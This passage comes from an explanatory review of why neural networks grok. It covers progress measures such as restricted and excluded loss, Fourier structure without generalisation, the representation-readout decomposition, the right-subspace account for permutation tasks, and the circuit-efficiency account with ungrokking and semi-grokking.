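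The way the algorithm's parts depend on each other also suggests why the growth should start slowly. The waves in the embedding matrix are useful only if the neurons combine them, and those combinations are useful only if the output weights turn them into scores. While every part is rough, improving any one of them barely lowers the loss, so the optimiser barely changes it. As each part improves, the others become more useful and the changes get larger. Nanda and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about circuits in general and say their evidence is only suggestive.

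They illustrate it with a circuit in language models that continues repeated sequences. One attention head records which symbol came before each symbol, and a second uses that record to find what followed the current symbol last time. When the researchers trained a network on random symbols with a repeated stretch, it formed both heads, even though neither could lower the loss without something like the other. They favour the explanation that a freshly initialised network already contains faint, partial versions of many circuits, and that training strengthens those that help even slightly. In the growth equation from the previous section, this corresponds to a small starting strength g0 and a growth rate proportional to g.

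None of this predicts when a network will grok. Nanda and colleagues concede that they had no criterion for predicting it and did not know how far restricted loss has to fall, or excluded loss to rise, before test accuracy must follow. A list of the algorithm's parts also does not determine how fast they grow. The researchers called for theory that would let others use progress measures for prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the delay can be predicted from a task and an architecture.

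The account therefore explains well why the jump does not come without warning, and it can show how far along a run was at a given point once the run is complete. It does much less to explain why one seed took longer than another. Saying that the circuit formed more slowly in the slower run mostly restates the difference in more detail.

### Choosing the frequencies with hindsight

Nanda and colleagues read the key frequencies off each run's final checkpoint. The frequencies differ from seed to seed, so someone watching the run at step 3,000 would not have known which 20 waves to keep. In this form, restricted and excluded loss can only be used to analyze a run after it has finished.

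If we select the frequencies that ended up large and plot their past, we will probably see them grow. That plot doesn't show whether other frequencies grew just as quickly for a while and then faded. If many did, the early growth of the selected frequencies would be weaker evidence that the transition was under way.

In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues partly remedy this by computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, which requires no knowledge of the final checkpoint. They report broadly similar curves for this version but don't plot them. The Gini coefficient doesn't require the final frequencies either, but it rises sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss is already dropping.

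So researchers could compute the measures during training on modular addition, because they already know from earlier networks to track frequencies. On a task that nobody has reverse-engineered, they would first need to work out what to track from a network that had finished grokking.

The warning may also be short. Lin and Wang adapted restricted loss to parity matching, a task in which the network decides whether two numbers have the same parity (both odd or both even). Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. In their example run, the network had fitted its training examples by epoch 375 but did not reach 95% test accuracy until about epoch 9,600. Restricted loss showed no progress for almost all of that time.

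Yet training did change in the meantime. Lin and Wang briefly raised or lowered the weight decay at different moments and recorded when each altered run generalised. In the example run, early changes had no consistent effect on the timing. From around epoch 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, larger increases made the network generalise earlier, and larger decreases made it generalise later. Something relevant to the timing had therefore changed thousands of epochs before test accuracy moved, and a measure they had modelled on restricted loss did not detect it. A measure derived from the finished mechanism tracks how well that mechanism works, which may be only the last part of what prepares the network to generalise.

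Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, also found little warning, this time on modular addition itself. In a two-layer transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 197, restricted and excluded accuracy closely tracked test accuracy. This is one run, and accuracy measures only whether an answer is right, so the corresponding losses might have changed earlier. Still, we can't assume that restricted loss will fall long before test loss, as it did for Nanda and colleagues, even when the task is the same.

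### Fourier structure without generalisation

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which Fourier structure appears in a network that never generalises. This suggests that the appearance of Fourier structure is a poor sign that generalisation is coming.

They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. With the usual random split, it grokked. They then changed only the split, keeping (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side, so that the network could no longer train on 3 + 5 and be tested on 5 + 3. The training set still had 4,704 or 4,705 pairs. In ten repeats with different seeds and splits, test accuracy stayed low and the network never grokked.

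At the same time, some frequencies in the weights between the neurons and the scores were stronger than others. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign of slight progress but call it a misleading progress measure, because the network was getting no closer to generalising. In their view, Fourier structure accompanies grokking but doesn't guarantee it.

However, the concentration was much weaker than in the run that grokked, as Tian and colleagues point out. A strong circuit could still produce the jump even if a weak one never prevails over the memorised part. Their evidence also concerns the relative strength of frequencies in the weights, so it is more like the Gini coefficient than restricted or excluded loss. Some frequencies could be strong without the network using them together to add.

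But this reply needs a threshold between weak and strong concentration, and that threshold can't be the same for every network. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, instead of weight decay. At a dropout rate of 0.2, these networks reached about 99.6% test accuracy, even though the Gini coefficients were only about 0.2 for the embedding matrix and 0.46 for the output weights. By the standard of the networks trained with weight decay, they would seem to have barely begun. Weak concentration therefore means little until researchers compare it with runs that grokked under the same conditions, as Tian and colleagues did.

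Tian and colleagues attribute the failure to the symmetric split giving the network less information. Because a + b equals b + a, a network that has seen one order in effect has the answer to the other. A random half of the table includes at least one order of about 75% of the pairs, while the symmetric half covers only 50%. When they gradually relaxed the symmetry, grokking returned at 65% to 68% coverage. With ordinary random splits of different sizes, it appeared at 64% to 70%. These ranges are close, so the failure was probably due to low coverage rather than some other peculiarity of symmetric splits.

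There is no universal minimum here either. The network in the running case trained on a random 30% of the table, which covers about 51% of the pairs in at least one order, and it grokked at around step 10,000. It had a larger table to learn from and strong weight decay, whereas Tian and colleagues used dropout and no weight decay. They trained for 150,000 epochs, but some of the ten networks may have had low test accuracy at the end because they were learning very slowly. If so, the slight Fourier structure would have been an accurate sign of a circuit that was growing too slowly to raise test accuracy before training ended. Checkpoints could help settle this. A circuit that had stopped growing at a low level would support Tian and colleagues' reading, and one that was still getting stronger would support the progress measure.

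### Measures that need no known algorithm

Nanda and colleagues called for progress measures that don't depend on the task, because their own took a lot of manual work and applied to a single problem. Several groups have since proposed some.

Tang and colleagues measure the shape that a network's embeddings form. They treat each number's embedding as a point, connect points within a certain distance of each other, and gradually increase that distance. Loops appear and later fill in, and a loop that lasts over a wide range of distances indicates that the points are arranged in something like a ring. The longest-lasting loop scored about 0.08 during memorisation, and this score rose sharply to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the networks generalised. When the researchers shuffled so many training labels that the network could no longer generalise, the signal also broke down. The method requires no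 knowledge of the key frequencies, but it gives no advance notice of generalisation because the loop score rises together with test accuracy.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, called the representation-readout decomposition. It divides a network just before the last layer. The *encoder* is everything up to that point, and it turns an input into a list of numbers called a representation. The *readout* is the final set of weights, which turns the representation into scores. The two parts can learn at different speeds, and Chou and colleagues argue that grokking happens when the readout fits the training examples before the encoder has produced representations that generalise.

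To assess the encoder, they group inputs by their right answer, so that each answer has its own cloud of points. In a good representation, a flat boundary separates any two clouds easily. The researchers test how robust this separation is by projecting the clouds onto randomly chosen spaces with fewer dimensions, much as one might look at the shadows of two objects from random angles. Let p(n) be the probability that two clouds are still separable after projection onto n dimensions. The *critical dimension* is then

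N_crit = Σ (1 − p(n)), summed over n from 1 to the full number of dimensions.

If the clouds were never separable in fewer than 20 dimensions and always separable in 20 or more, N_crit would be 19. In general, N_crit is close to the number of dimensions at which the chance of separation passes one half. It is low for compact, well-separated clouds, because they can be separated from almost any angle, and high for long clouds lying side by side, even if some boundary would separate them perfectly.

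For the readout, the researchers use a measure called NTK alignment, which compares two tables. For each pair of examples, one table records how similar their representations are, and the other records whether they have the same answer. Under idealised conditions, the numerator of this measure is proportional to how fast the loss would initially fall if one froze the encoder and trained a new readout from zero. If alignment is much higher on training examples than on test examples, the readout is learning in a direction that suits the training examples more than the test examples.

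Chou and colleagues applied these measures to modular addition, permutations of five objects and sparse parity. They trained a transformer and a simpler network on each task, with three seeds, and tested whether the encoder improves before test accuracy starts to rise. They define the start of the rise as the moment test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum, or 60% accuracy for sparse parity, where guessing already gives 50%. If the encoder began to learn only then, the critical dimension should stay flat until that moment and then drop.

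The alignment fell gradually. Depending on the task and the network, roughly 20 to 80% of the total fall on training examples and 5 to 50% of the fall on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise. The gap in alignment between training and test examples was typically widest after the network had fitted its training examples and before it began to generalise, and it shrank as grokking completed. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. But these runs mostly had more training data, and often a different initial scale or learning rate, so they don't show that the readout's bias caused the delay. The evidence is weaker for the sparse parity transformer, one of the six combinations of task and network, because it clearly grokked with only one seed out of three.

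The result doesn't rely on the finished algorithm, and it supports the tracing view's central claim that the network improves internally before its test accuracy does. It also shows that the amount of this hidden progress varies a lot. At 5%, almost all of the improvement on test examples comes with the jump or after it. The shares also include whatever the encoder learned while the network was still fitting its training examples, so the plateau's share is even smaller.

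Researchers could compute the critical dimension while a network trains, since it takes about a minute per checkpoint and needs only labelled examples, not the final weights. But they can calculate "20% of the total fall" only after the fall is over. Early in a run, they would see the critical dimension falling without knowing how low it has to go, so they would still lack the criterion that Nanda and colleagues were missing.

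The decomposition can also detect delays that don't come from slow hidden progress. Chou and colleagues re-examined the handwritten-digit example from *Omnigrok*, in which Liu and colleagues had induced grokking by enlarging the initial weights and training on only 1,000 images. To judge the encoder separately from the network's own readout, they froze the encoder and trained a new readout on top. During the plateau, the new readout's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representations were getting worse. The network eventually reached a test accuracy of only about 80%. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared. In the original setup, someone searching earlier checkpoints for gradual growth of the final solution would have found the representations deteriorating for much of the plateau.

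## The view that the delay is a search for a known destination

Researchers usually learn what to look for in earlier checkpoints from a network that has already grokked. Jeong and colleagues instead compute part of the end state from the task itself, before any training. They argue that a network generalises once its embeddings reach a particular small part of the space available to them, called the *right subspace*, and that the delay is the time this search takes. If they are right, knowing the end state helps to explain the timing, because it gives researchers a quantity they can measure and change during training.

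Their main task is composing permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. There are 120 of these, and performing two in turn has the same effect as a single permutation, which the network must predict. The set-up follows *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023), with a separate embedding matrix for each of the two inputs and one layer of neurons that combines them.

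### Computing the subspace before training

Each coordinate of the embedding has one value for each of the 120 permutations. These values form a list of 120 numbers, and all such lists form a 120-dimensional space. For modular addition, waves of different frequencies divide up the corresponding space. For permutations, the space is divided into blocks, which are the counterparts of frequencies. Relabeling every permutation x as gx or as xg, for any fixed permutation g, turns each list in a block into another list in the same block. A block contains no smaller subspace with this property.

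Permutations of five objects have seven blocks:

| Block | Dimensions | Tells all 120 permutations apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | no |
| Sign | 1 | no |
| Position | 16 | yes |
| Position times sign | 16 | yes |
| Two larger blocks | 25 each | yes |
| Largest block | 36 | yes |

The constant block gives every permutation the same number. The sign block gives +1 to permutations that an even number of swaps can produce and −1 to the others. The lists in the position block are weighted sums of facts such as "object 2 ends up in fourth place", shifted so that they average zero.

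A classical formula gives a matrix P that keeps the part of a list lying in a chosen block and removes the rest:

P = (d/120) Σ χ(g) R(g), summed over all 120 permutations g.

Here d is the square root of the block's number of dimensions, R(g) is the matrix that relabels each x as gx, and χ(g) is the block's character at g. For the position block, d is 4 and χ(g) is one less than the number of objects that g leaves in place. We can calculate characters from the multiplication table alone, so we can compute P before training. On modular addition, the same formula picks out the sine and cosine of one Fourier frequency.

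Jeong and colleagues then set two requirements. The first is *faithfulness*, meaning that the chosen blocks must together distinguish every permutation. The sign block alone fails, because it has the same value for 60 permutations.

The second is *completeness*, meaning the embedding must contain the whole of each chosen block. To find where object 1 ends up after two rearrangements, we need to know where the first sends it and where the second sends whatever is in that place. An embedding with only some of these facts may still give every permutation its own code, but it lacks terms the calculation needs.

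A right subspace consists of all the dimensions in any faithful set of blocks, and a *minimal* right subspace has as few dimensions as possible. On this task, the minimum is 16 of the 120 dimensions. The position block and the position-times-sign block each have this minimum size.

### How unique the destination is

A 120-dimensional space contains infinitely many 16-dimensional subspaces. Jeong and colleagues use a symmetry of the task to rule out almost all of them. Multiplying the first input by g on the left and the second by h on the right changes the answer from ab to g(ab)h. This renames the permutations but leaves the task the same, so they require the subspace to stay the same under such renaming on both sides. They prove in their first theorem that only subspaces made up of whole blocks meet this requirement.

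They call the destination "essentially unique", but most of the uniqueness comes from requiring the fewest dimensions. Of the 128 possible combinations of the seven blocks, 124 are faithful, because including any one of the five larger blocks is enough. The theorem therefore reduces infinitely many candidates to 124, and requiring the fewest dimensions reduces those to two.

It isn't obvious that training should prefer the smallest. The completeness requirement rests on a proof in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023). The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, for weights of a given size. The paper proves that, for permutations of five objects, the network with the largest margin uses every block except the constant one. However, the proof covers networks with squared activations and at least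 1,190 neurons, trained on the complete table, whereas Stander and colleagues used 128 neurons.

Experiments also show more variety than two candidates. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained 50 networks on this task. Most often a network used two blocks, typically sign and position, but some used more, and some learned 25-dimensional blocks. Stander and colleagues likewise found that many of their networks used a mixture of structures.

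In Jeong and colleagues' own twenty runs without intervention, the position block won every time. The median share of the final embeddings' squared size in its subspace was 0.905, against the 0.133 (16/120) expected by chance. But in eight of the twenty runs the share was only between 0.33 and 0.58, and the networks still generalised fully. Training in this set-up therefore usually leads to the minimal subspace, but networks can generalise with much of their embedding outside it.

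The right subspace also doesn't fully specify the algorithm, since one can compute the subspace without knowing how the neurons use it. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks multiply matrices, while Stander and colleagues concluded from the same set-up that they track membership in certain sets of permutations, such as all those that put object 1 in fifth place. Both groups nevertheless found that the weights concentrate on a few blocks.

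### Giving the subspace and taking it away

The simplest test is to give the network the right subspace. When Jeong and colleagues applied P to the embeddings at every step to keep them in that subspace, the median grokking step fell from 64,050 to 150, and the delay disappeared in all twenty runs. The delay also shrank sharply on twelve groups (tables with the same kind of structure) of up to 720 elements, and in transformers with one to twelve layers.

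Two controls count against the explanation that a network confined to a subspace learns faster because it is in some ways a different and simpler network. When the researchers applied P only once, before training, and then left the embeddings free, the network still grokked at 240 to 270 steps. When they confined the embeddings to a random subspace of the same size, the network never even fitted its training examples.

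The opposite test withholds the subspace. If the embeddings contain only the constant and sign blocks, the network can work out whether the answer is an even or an odd permutation, but it has no basis for choosing among the 60 permutations of that parity. Its accuracy over the whole table is therefore at most 1/60, whatever its later layers do and however long it trains. Jeong and colleagues' second theorem generalises this bound to other blocks, groups and tasks.

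They compared the resulting accuracy ceilings with 163 restricted set-ups, and the networks levelled off an average of 3.0% from the prediction. Some matches were exact. With only the constant and sign blocks in both the embeddings and the output weights, all ten networks got 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, and without the sign block all ten got 75. These numbers depend only on which pairs are in the test set.

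The ceilings are impressive predictions, but they are about lost information, not time. A network that receives the same input for two different permutations can't tell them apart, whether or not an ordinary network spends its plateau searching. Jeong and colleagues accept this and rely on their timing results for the claim that the delay is a search.

### Starting closer

For the main timing experiment, Jeong and colleagues rotated the initial embeddings so that a chosen share of their squared size lay in the right subspace, without changing the total size. They call this share the alignment. If a is the initial alignment, the grokking step followed the curve

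t0 + C a^(−p)

where t0, C and p are constants fitted to the runs. With their fitted p of 3.2, doubling the initial alignment divides the second term by about nine. They had registered five candidate curves before seeing any data, and this one fitted best.

They also fitted the curve without the untouched runs and used it to predict when those runs would grok. It placed the median at step 63,158, within 1.4% of the observed 64,050, while the other four curves missed by at least 29%. None of the rotated runs started at the chance alignment, so the curve had to extrapolate. This success means that runs with a head start, which grok sooner, can be used to forecast the typical delay of runs without one.

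As a control, they rotated the embeddings towards a random 16-dimensional subspace by the same amounts. This had no detectable effect on the delay, so concentrating the embeddings in a few dimensions helps only if they are the right dimensions.

In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) tested a similar idea on addition modulo 97 by adding a second training goal that pulled together the network's internal representations of examples in the same group. When examples were grouped by their sum, 22 of 30 runs generalised within 50,000 steps. The fastest generalised at step 2,000, compared with step 5,500 for the same seed without the added goal. When the groups were random, none of 20 did. Howe also grouped examples by their difference, a − b, which requires the same waves as the sum but combines them differently. With these groups, 14 of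 15 runs generalised, but typically no faster than without the added goal.

This supports the view that the target matters, but the effect on speed was much less reliable than in the permutation experiments. Even at the strongest setting, same-sum groups sped up only six of ten runs, and two did not grok in time. When Howe also held the weight norm low, all ten grokked, a median of 8.6 times sooner than in ordinary training. So pushing a network towards the right structure does not by itself determine how soon it groks.

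The form of the curve says something about how alignment might grow. Jeong and colleagues assume that a head start compounds and that grokking follows soon after the alignment passes a threshold. One simple rule with this property is

da/dt = k a^(p+1)

where k sets the pace. The time to climb from a to a threshold a* is then (a^(−p) − a*^(−p))/(kp), which has the form of their curve, with C equal to 1/(kp). Growth in proportion to a, as in the early stage of the growth equation used above for a generalising circuit, would give a logarithmic curve instead. A logarithmic curve was one of the four that fitted worse.

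But this rule is only one possibility. Jeong and colleagues say that they have not established the mechanism, and that their curve predicts the grokking step without describing the path the alignment takes. A single threshold for all runs is also hard to reconcile with the untouched networks, because their median alignment at the grokking step was 0.545 and some never reached that value.

### The plateau in untouched runs

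Jeong and colleagues also used the blocks to measure what untouched networks do during the plateau. They split the scores into a part the blocks account for and a remainder that reflects memorisation. At step 10,000, the sign block made up 0.96 of the first part, although it can't raise accuracy above one in 60. The position block grew later. On the median trajectory, it overtook the sign block, then the memorised part fell to zero, and then test accuracy completed its jump.

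This fits what Chughtai and colleagues had seen. In the network they examined most closely, the sign block appeared around step 250 and the position block around step 50,000. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) may explain the order. It derives which features can emerge in a simplified two-layer network. In an early stage of training, each neuron's weights change in the direction that increases a mathematical function whose peaks correspond to blocks. The peak for the sign block is four times as high as the peak for the position block.

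The position block's slow rise could still just reflect some other process that controls the delay. To test this, Jeong and colleagues paused five untouched runs at step 5,000, rotated their embeddings towards the right subspace and resumed training. All five grokked sooner, and the median delay fell by a factor of 2.2. Resuming without the rotation reproduced the original run exactly. Because each run served as its own control, this is good evidence that increasing alignment with that subspace makes networks generalise sooner.

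The same rotation at step 30,000 shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.4. Jeong and colleagues interpret this smaller effect as a sign of a search, because help makes more difference earlier in a search. But an earlier intervention also has more waiting left to remove. For a run that would otherwise grok at the median step, both rotations cut the *remaining* wait by a similar factor, about 2.4 at step 5,000 and 2.2 at step 30,000, so the comparison adds little evidence for a search.

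Rotating the embeddings away from the right subspace did not delay grokking. When Jeong and colleagues pushed the alignment below its chance level this way, it recovered within 1,400 steps. If alignment fully measured the network's progress, lowering it should have delayed grokking. Perhaps the rest of the network, such as the neurons' input weights or the output weights, already favoured the right subspace and pulled the embeddings back. The researchers write that they don't know what restores the alignment.

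The process looks more like steady growth towards a target than trial and error, which "search" may also suggest but their evidence contradicts. Increasing the power of the random noise in the updates a hundredfold changed the delay by a factor of only 1.10, and networks still grokked without this noise.

### Why one run takes longer than another

The alignment curve explains some differences in timing well. If one network starts with twice the usual alignment and groks much sooner, the extra alignment is the reason, and the placebo rotations show that it has to be alignment with this subspace.

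The curve does not explain the nearly sixfold range of grokking steps among the untouched runs. Those runs all start with an alignment near 0.133, because random embeddings spread almost evenly over the 120 dimensions. With embeddings of the size that Stander and colleagues used, chance should shift the starting alignment by only 1 or 2%, which changes the predicted grokking step by roughly 5%. The curve could account for the whole range only if the starting alignments of the slowest and fastest runs differed by a factor of at least 1.7.

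Other evidence also suggests that the appearance of the right structure is a poor guide to when a particular run groks. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, recorded when at least half of a layer's neurons came to favour the same block. In half of the runs on the permutation table, this happened before the network had memorised its training examples. Across nine tasks, the rank correlation between this step and the grokking step was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the runs came in the same order on both. The correlation was 0.53 for permutations, but that result does not hold up after correcting for the number of tasks tested. An earlier version of the paper presented this kind of agreement as a causal precursor of grokking, but Sivasankar has withdrawn that claim. The measure differs from embedding alignment, and the networks were transformers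 trained in small batches, so this is only indirect evidence against Jeong and colleagues' view.

Jeong and colleagues report that different random splits of the same table change the delay by tens of thousands of steps, while the network still ends in the same subspace. Across five splits, the median grokking step of ten runs without intervention ranged from about 73,000 to 85,000, though individual seeds vary so widely that chance could account for much of this range. When the right subspace was imposed, the median was 150 for every split. Because the splits share a destination, it can't explain any difference in delay between them.

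The destination also doesn't determine whether there is a delay. When Jeong and colleagues updated the weights on small batches of examples instead of the whole training set, networks that hadn't been given the right subspace memorised and generalised at almost the same time. Compared with training on the whole set, the search took about a fortieth as many passes through the data, and memorisation took about three times as many. Giving the network the right subspace still made it generalise 74 times sooner. The delay therefore depends on how fast the network memorises as well as how fast it searches, and the speed of memorisation has no obvious connection to the right subspace.

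Jeong and colleagues' best reply is that the right subspace is what the network is searching for, while theories about the optimiser describe how fast the search goes. For example, weight decay accounted for most of a range from 45,700 to 137,600 steps among runs that started at the chance alignment, but a head start shortened the delay by nearly the same proportion at every setting. When the subspace was imposed, the same changes in noise and weight decay moved the grokking step by only 130 steps. These settings therefore seem to mainly affect how long the network takes to find the subspace, and hardly affect what follows.

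This reply explains persuasively what happens during the delay. It also shows that knowing the end state is useful for more than describing a finished network, since without it nobody would have known which way to rotate the embeddings. But explaining how long the delay lasts still requires a rate. In the growth equation that rate was r, and here it is mostly contained in C, which researchers have to fit to completed runs.

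Theory can supply such quantities in simpler problems. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, studied a method that estimates a hidden set of parameters using each example once. They proved that, except in the simplest tasks, the method uses almost all its data to search for a weak match with the right answer, then progresses rapidly. They also used a property of the loss to derive how the amount of data needed grows with the number of dimensions. Jeong and colleagues have no comparable derivation for permutations, and their fitted exponent p rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when they repeated the experiment with a second set of seeds.

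## The view that a cheaper circuit displaces a memorising one

The subspace account follows a single solution as it grows. But a network on the plateau already has another solution, which fits the training examples perfectly, and test accuracy can't rise until the network relies on it less. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between the two. It argues that a network memorises first because memorising is quick, and weight decay then shifts the network towards a general rule that fits the same examples with smaller weights.

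### Efficiency and the three conditions

Varma and colleagues treat weight decay as a penalty on the weight norm P, added to the training loss:

total loss = training loss + (α/2) P²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even after a circuit gets every training example right, larger scores still lower the training loss, but they take larger weights, which raise the penalty. Training settles where the two pressures balance.

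One circuit is more *efficient* than another if it needs a smaller weight norm to produce scores of the same size. Varma and colleagues argue that a network will grok under three conditions:

- It can fit the training set in two ways, one that generalises well and one that doesn't.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- Training builds the generalising circuit more slowly.

They also work out how a network should divide its strength between the memorising and generalising circuits. Suppose multiplying every weight in a circuit by c multiplies its scores by c^κ, where κ would be the number of layers in a simple network. Running a circuit at w times its standard strength then takes a norm of w^(1/κ) P, where P is now the norm it needs at standard strength. If both circuits give the same scores on the training examples, the training loss depends only on their total strength, so the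 penalty alone determines the split. For κ below 2, the best split gives each circuit a strength proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). With κ at 1.2, a memorising circuit that needs twice the norm gets an eighth of the generalising circuit's strength. For κ of 2 or more, the circuit that needs the smaller norm gets all the strength.

Varma and colleagues showed in a small simulation that the three conditions are sufficient for grokking. They replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables, one memorising and one generalising, and let training adjust only how strongly each contributed. With all three conditions in place, the test loss fell after a delay. When they made the generalising table less efficient than the memorising one, the test loss stayed high. When training could strengthen both equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss, so there was no grokking.

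The researchers made the generalising table slow to grow by choosing a small starting value by hand. Each table's strength was the product of two numbers, and training changes one in proportion to the other, so a product that starts with small numbers grows slowly. They started one of the generalising table's numbers at 0.005 and the corresponding number for the memorising table at 1. The 0.005 corresponds to g0 in the earlier growth equation. Making it smaller would delay grokking without changing which table ends up stronger.

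### Why memorising gets more expensive

Efficiency depends on the size of the training set. A network that already answers a new example correctly can keep the same weights when that example is added to the training set, but a network that gets it wrong needs additional weight to fit it. A general rule always gets new examples right, while a memorising circuit nearly always gets them wrong, so the memorising circuit should need more weight as the training set grows.

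The two costs should therefore be equal at some number of examples, which Varma and colleagues call the *critical dataset size*. With invented numbers, suppose memorising costs 0.5 units per example and the general rule costs 1,000 units however many examples there are. The costs are then equal at 2,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, memorising costs only 500 units, so the network should favour it. With 3,830, as in the running case of addition modulo 113, memorising costs 1,915 units, so the network should favour the general rule.

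This sum determines which circuit training settles on, but it contains no unit of time, so the same values are compatible with a changeover after 2,000 steps or after 2 million. It therefore provides an equilibrium explanation in the sense discussed earlier.

To measure the norm each kind of circuit needs, Varma and colleagues trained networks that could contain only one kind. Some learned random answers, which can only be memorised. Others trained on large parts of the real addition table, and the researchers kept those in which waves accounted for more than 95% of the size of the scores. To give the right answer the same score, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples, but the generalising networks didn't. This confirms the central assumption quite directly, although the norm needed also varied considerably between seeds.

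### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicts that if a network that has grokked continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size, it will stop generalising, because memorising is then more efficient. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*.

Networks trained on the full addition table modulo 113 were then trained further on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 examples, with ten seeds per size. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. On intermediate subsets, test accuracy settled between these two levels. The change from strong to near-zero test accuracy was sharp, and it came at the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay. The theory also predicts that this size won't depend on weight decay, because stronger decay increases the penalty on the memorising and generalising circuits in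 the same proportion. This loss of test accuracy, called ungrokking, also appeared on nine other tasks.

This is the best evidence for the competition account. Networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples, and the network already answered all the remaining ones correctly. It is hard to see why it would lose a working rule unless memorising had become more efficient.

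The second prediction is *semi-grokking*, in which a network trained from scratch on a dataset near the critical size ends up with a mixture of both circuits and reaches only middling test accuracy. This prediction is a weaker test because the theory also allows one circuit to take over completely. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one that settled at a test accuracy of 83%.

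Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps and then generalised fully. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% around step 8 million, stayed there for 10 million steps, and then rose to 100%. The weight norm dropped suddenly at the same time, so the researchers speculate that training had found a still more efficient circuit. They also guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more training. If so, some networks that seemed to have settled would still have improved, and the efficiency of their circuits alone could not have shown which.

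### When the starting point matters

The critical size depends on whether a network starts from random weights or from a general rule, so the circuits' relative efficiency does not fully determine it. One network trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked ended at about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

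They also found that, at small dataset sizes, networks that started from a general rule always ended with lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. So a solution with lower loss existed, but training from random weights had not reached it.

This limits what efficiency can explain about individual runs. Jeong and colleagues' permutation networks were all trained on the same number of examples, so a single critical dataset size can't explain why they grokked at such different times. Differences in efficiency between seeds might explain some of the variation, and Varma and colleagues suspect that in modular addition these differences come from the choice of key frequencies. But a more efficient circuit isn't necessarily learned sooner. To explain the runs that generalised in stages, Varma and colleagues suggest that the more efficient circuits were slower to learn.

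Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report an apparent counterexample to the critical size. They trained a network until it grokked addition modulo 113, then used it as a teacher for a second network, which learned addition modulo 107 partly by matching the teacher's output probabilities. With 20% of the table, the second network generalised quickly, while networks without a teacher had not generalised after 30,000 steps.

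But they use "critical" to mean the smallest training set from which a network generalises within the training budget, not the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Their 20% is about 2,290 examples, slightly above the range in which many of Varma and colleagues' networks needed millions of steps. The networks without a teacher may just have been slow, in which case the teacher changed the speed of learning and not the relative efficiency of the circuits.

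They also found that the taught networks generalised even without weight decay and while their weight norm was rising, which is harder for the theory to explain. Power and colleagues had already seen grokking without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues admit that this shows their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself also tends to favour the general rule, and that the speed of the changeover depends on the sum of this effect and that of weight decay. This is plausible, but their experiments on efficiency don't test it.

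### One circuit taking over inside a network

Varma and colleagues tracked the changeover by splitting a network's scores into a part made of waves and a remainder, which they attributed to memorising. In a randomly chosen run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. The wave part of the right answer's score overtook the remainder by about step 1,500, but test loss began to fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Between steps 200 and 1,500, both parts grew, which doesn't look like displacement. The weight norm fell over the same period, so the network was becoming more efficient overall. The split is also rough and tends to overstate the general rule's contribution, because both circuits raise the right answer's score on training examples.

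In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for competing circuits among a network's neurons. They used 1,000 training examples of sparse parity, a task in which only three of the 40 input positions matter. At each stage of training, they ranked the network's 1,000 neurons by the size of their incoming weights and found the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that reproduced all of the network's predictions. This set was large before the transition. As the network generalised, the set shrank to six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

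These few neurons had about the same average norm as the others until slightly before the transition, then grew rapidly while the rest slowly shrank. After the transition, the rest of the network also got worse at reproducing the full network's answers. This fits the view that a small circuit takes over from a diffuse one. But Merrill and colleagues picked out these neurons with hindsight, and their norms would have given little warning of the transition. In networks trained on addition modulo 31, a general circuit seems to form earlier. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured how widely the circuit was spread over the neurons in five runs, and found that it had already become more concentrated during the delay.

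Merrill and colleagues' paper complicates the picture of a contest between one memoriser and one general rule. Four neurons are enough to compute three-position parity, yet none of the networks they trained found that solution. Training therefore doesn't always find the most compact circuit. This doesn't contradict the efficiency account, because a circuit with fewer neurons doesn't necessarily have a smaller weight norm.

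The losing circuit is also "not exactly memorizing". In a separate experiment on modular addition, test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test pairs that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result. In division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, test accuracy before grokking was near zero. Varma and colleagues count this swapping as a kind of memorising, but it already generalises a little. Their explanation of the sharp jump assumes that no circuits of intermediate quality exist, and swapping is close to one.

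### Timing the two processes separately

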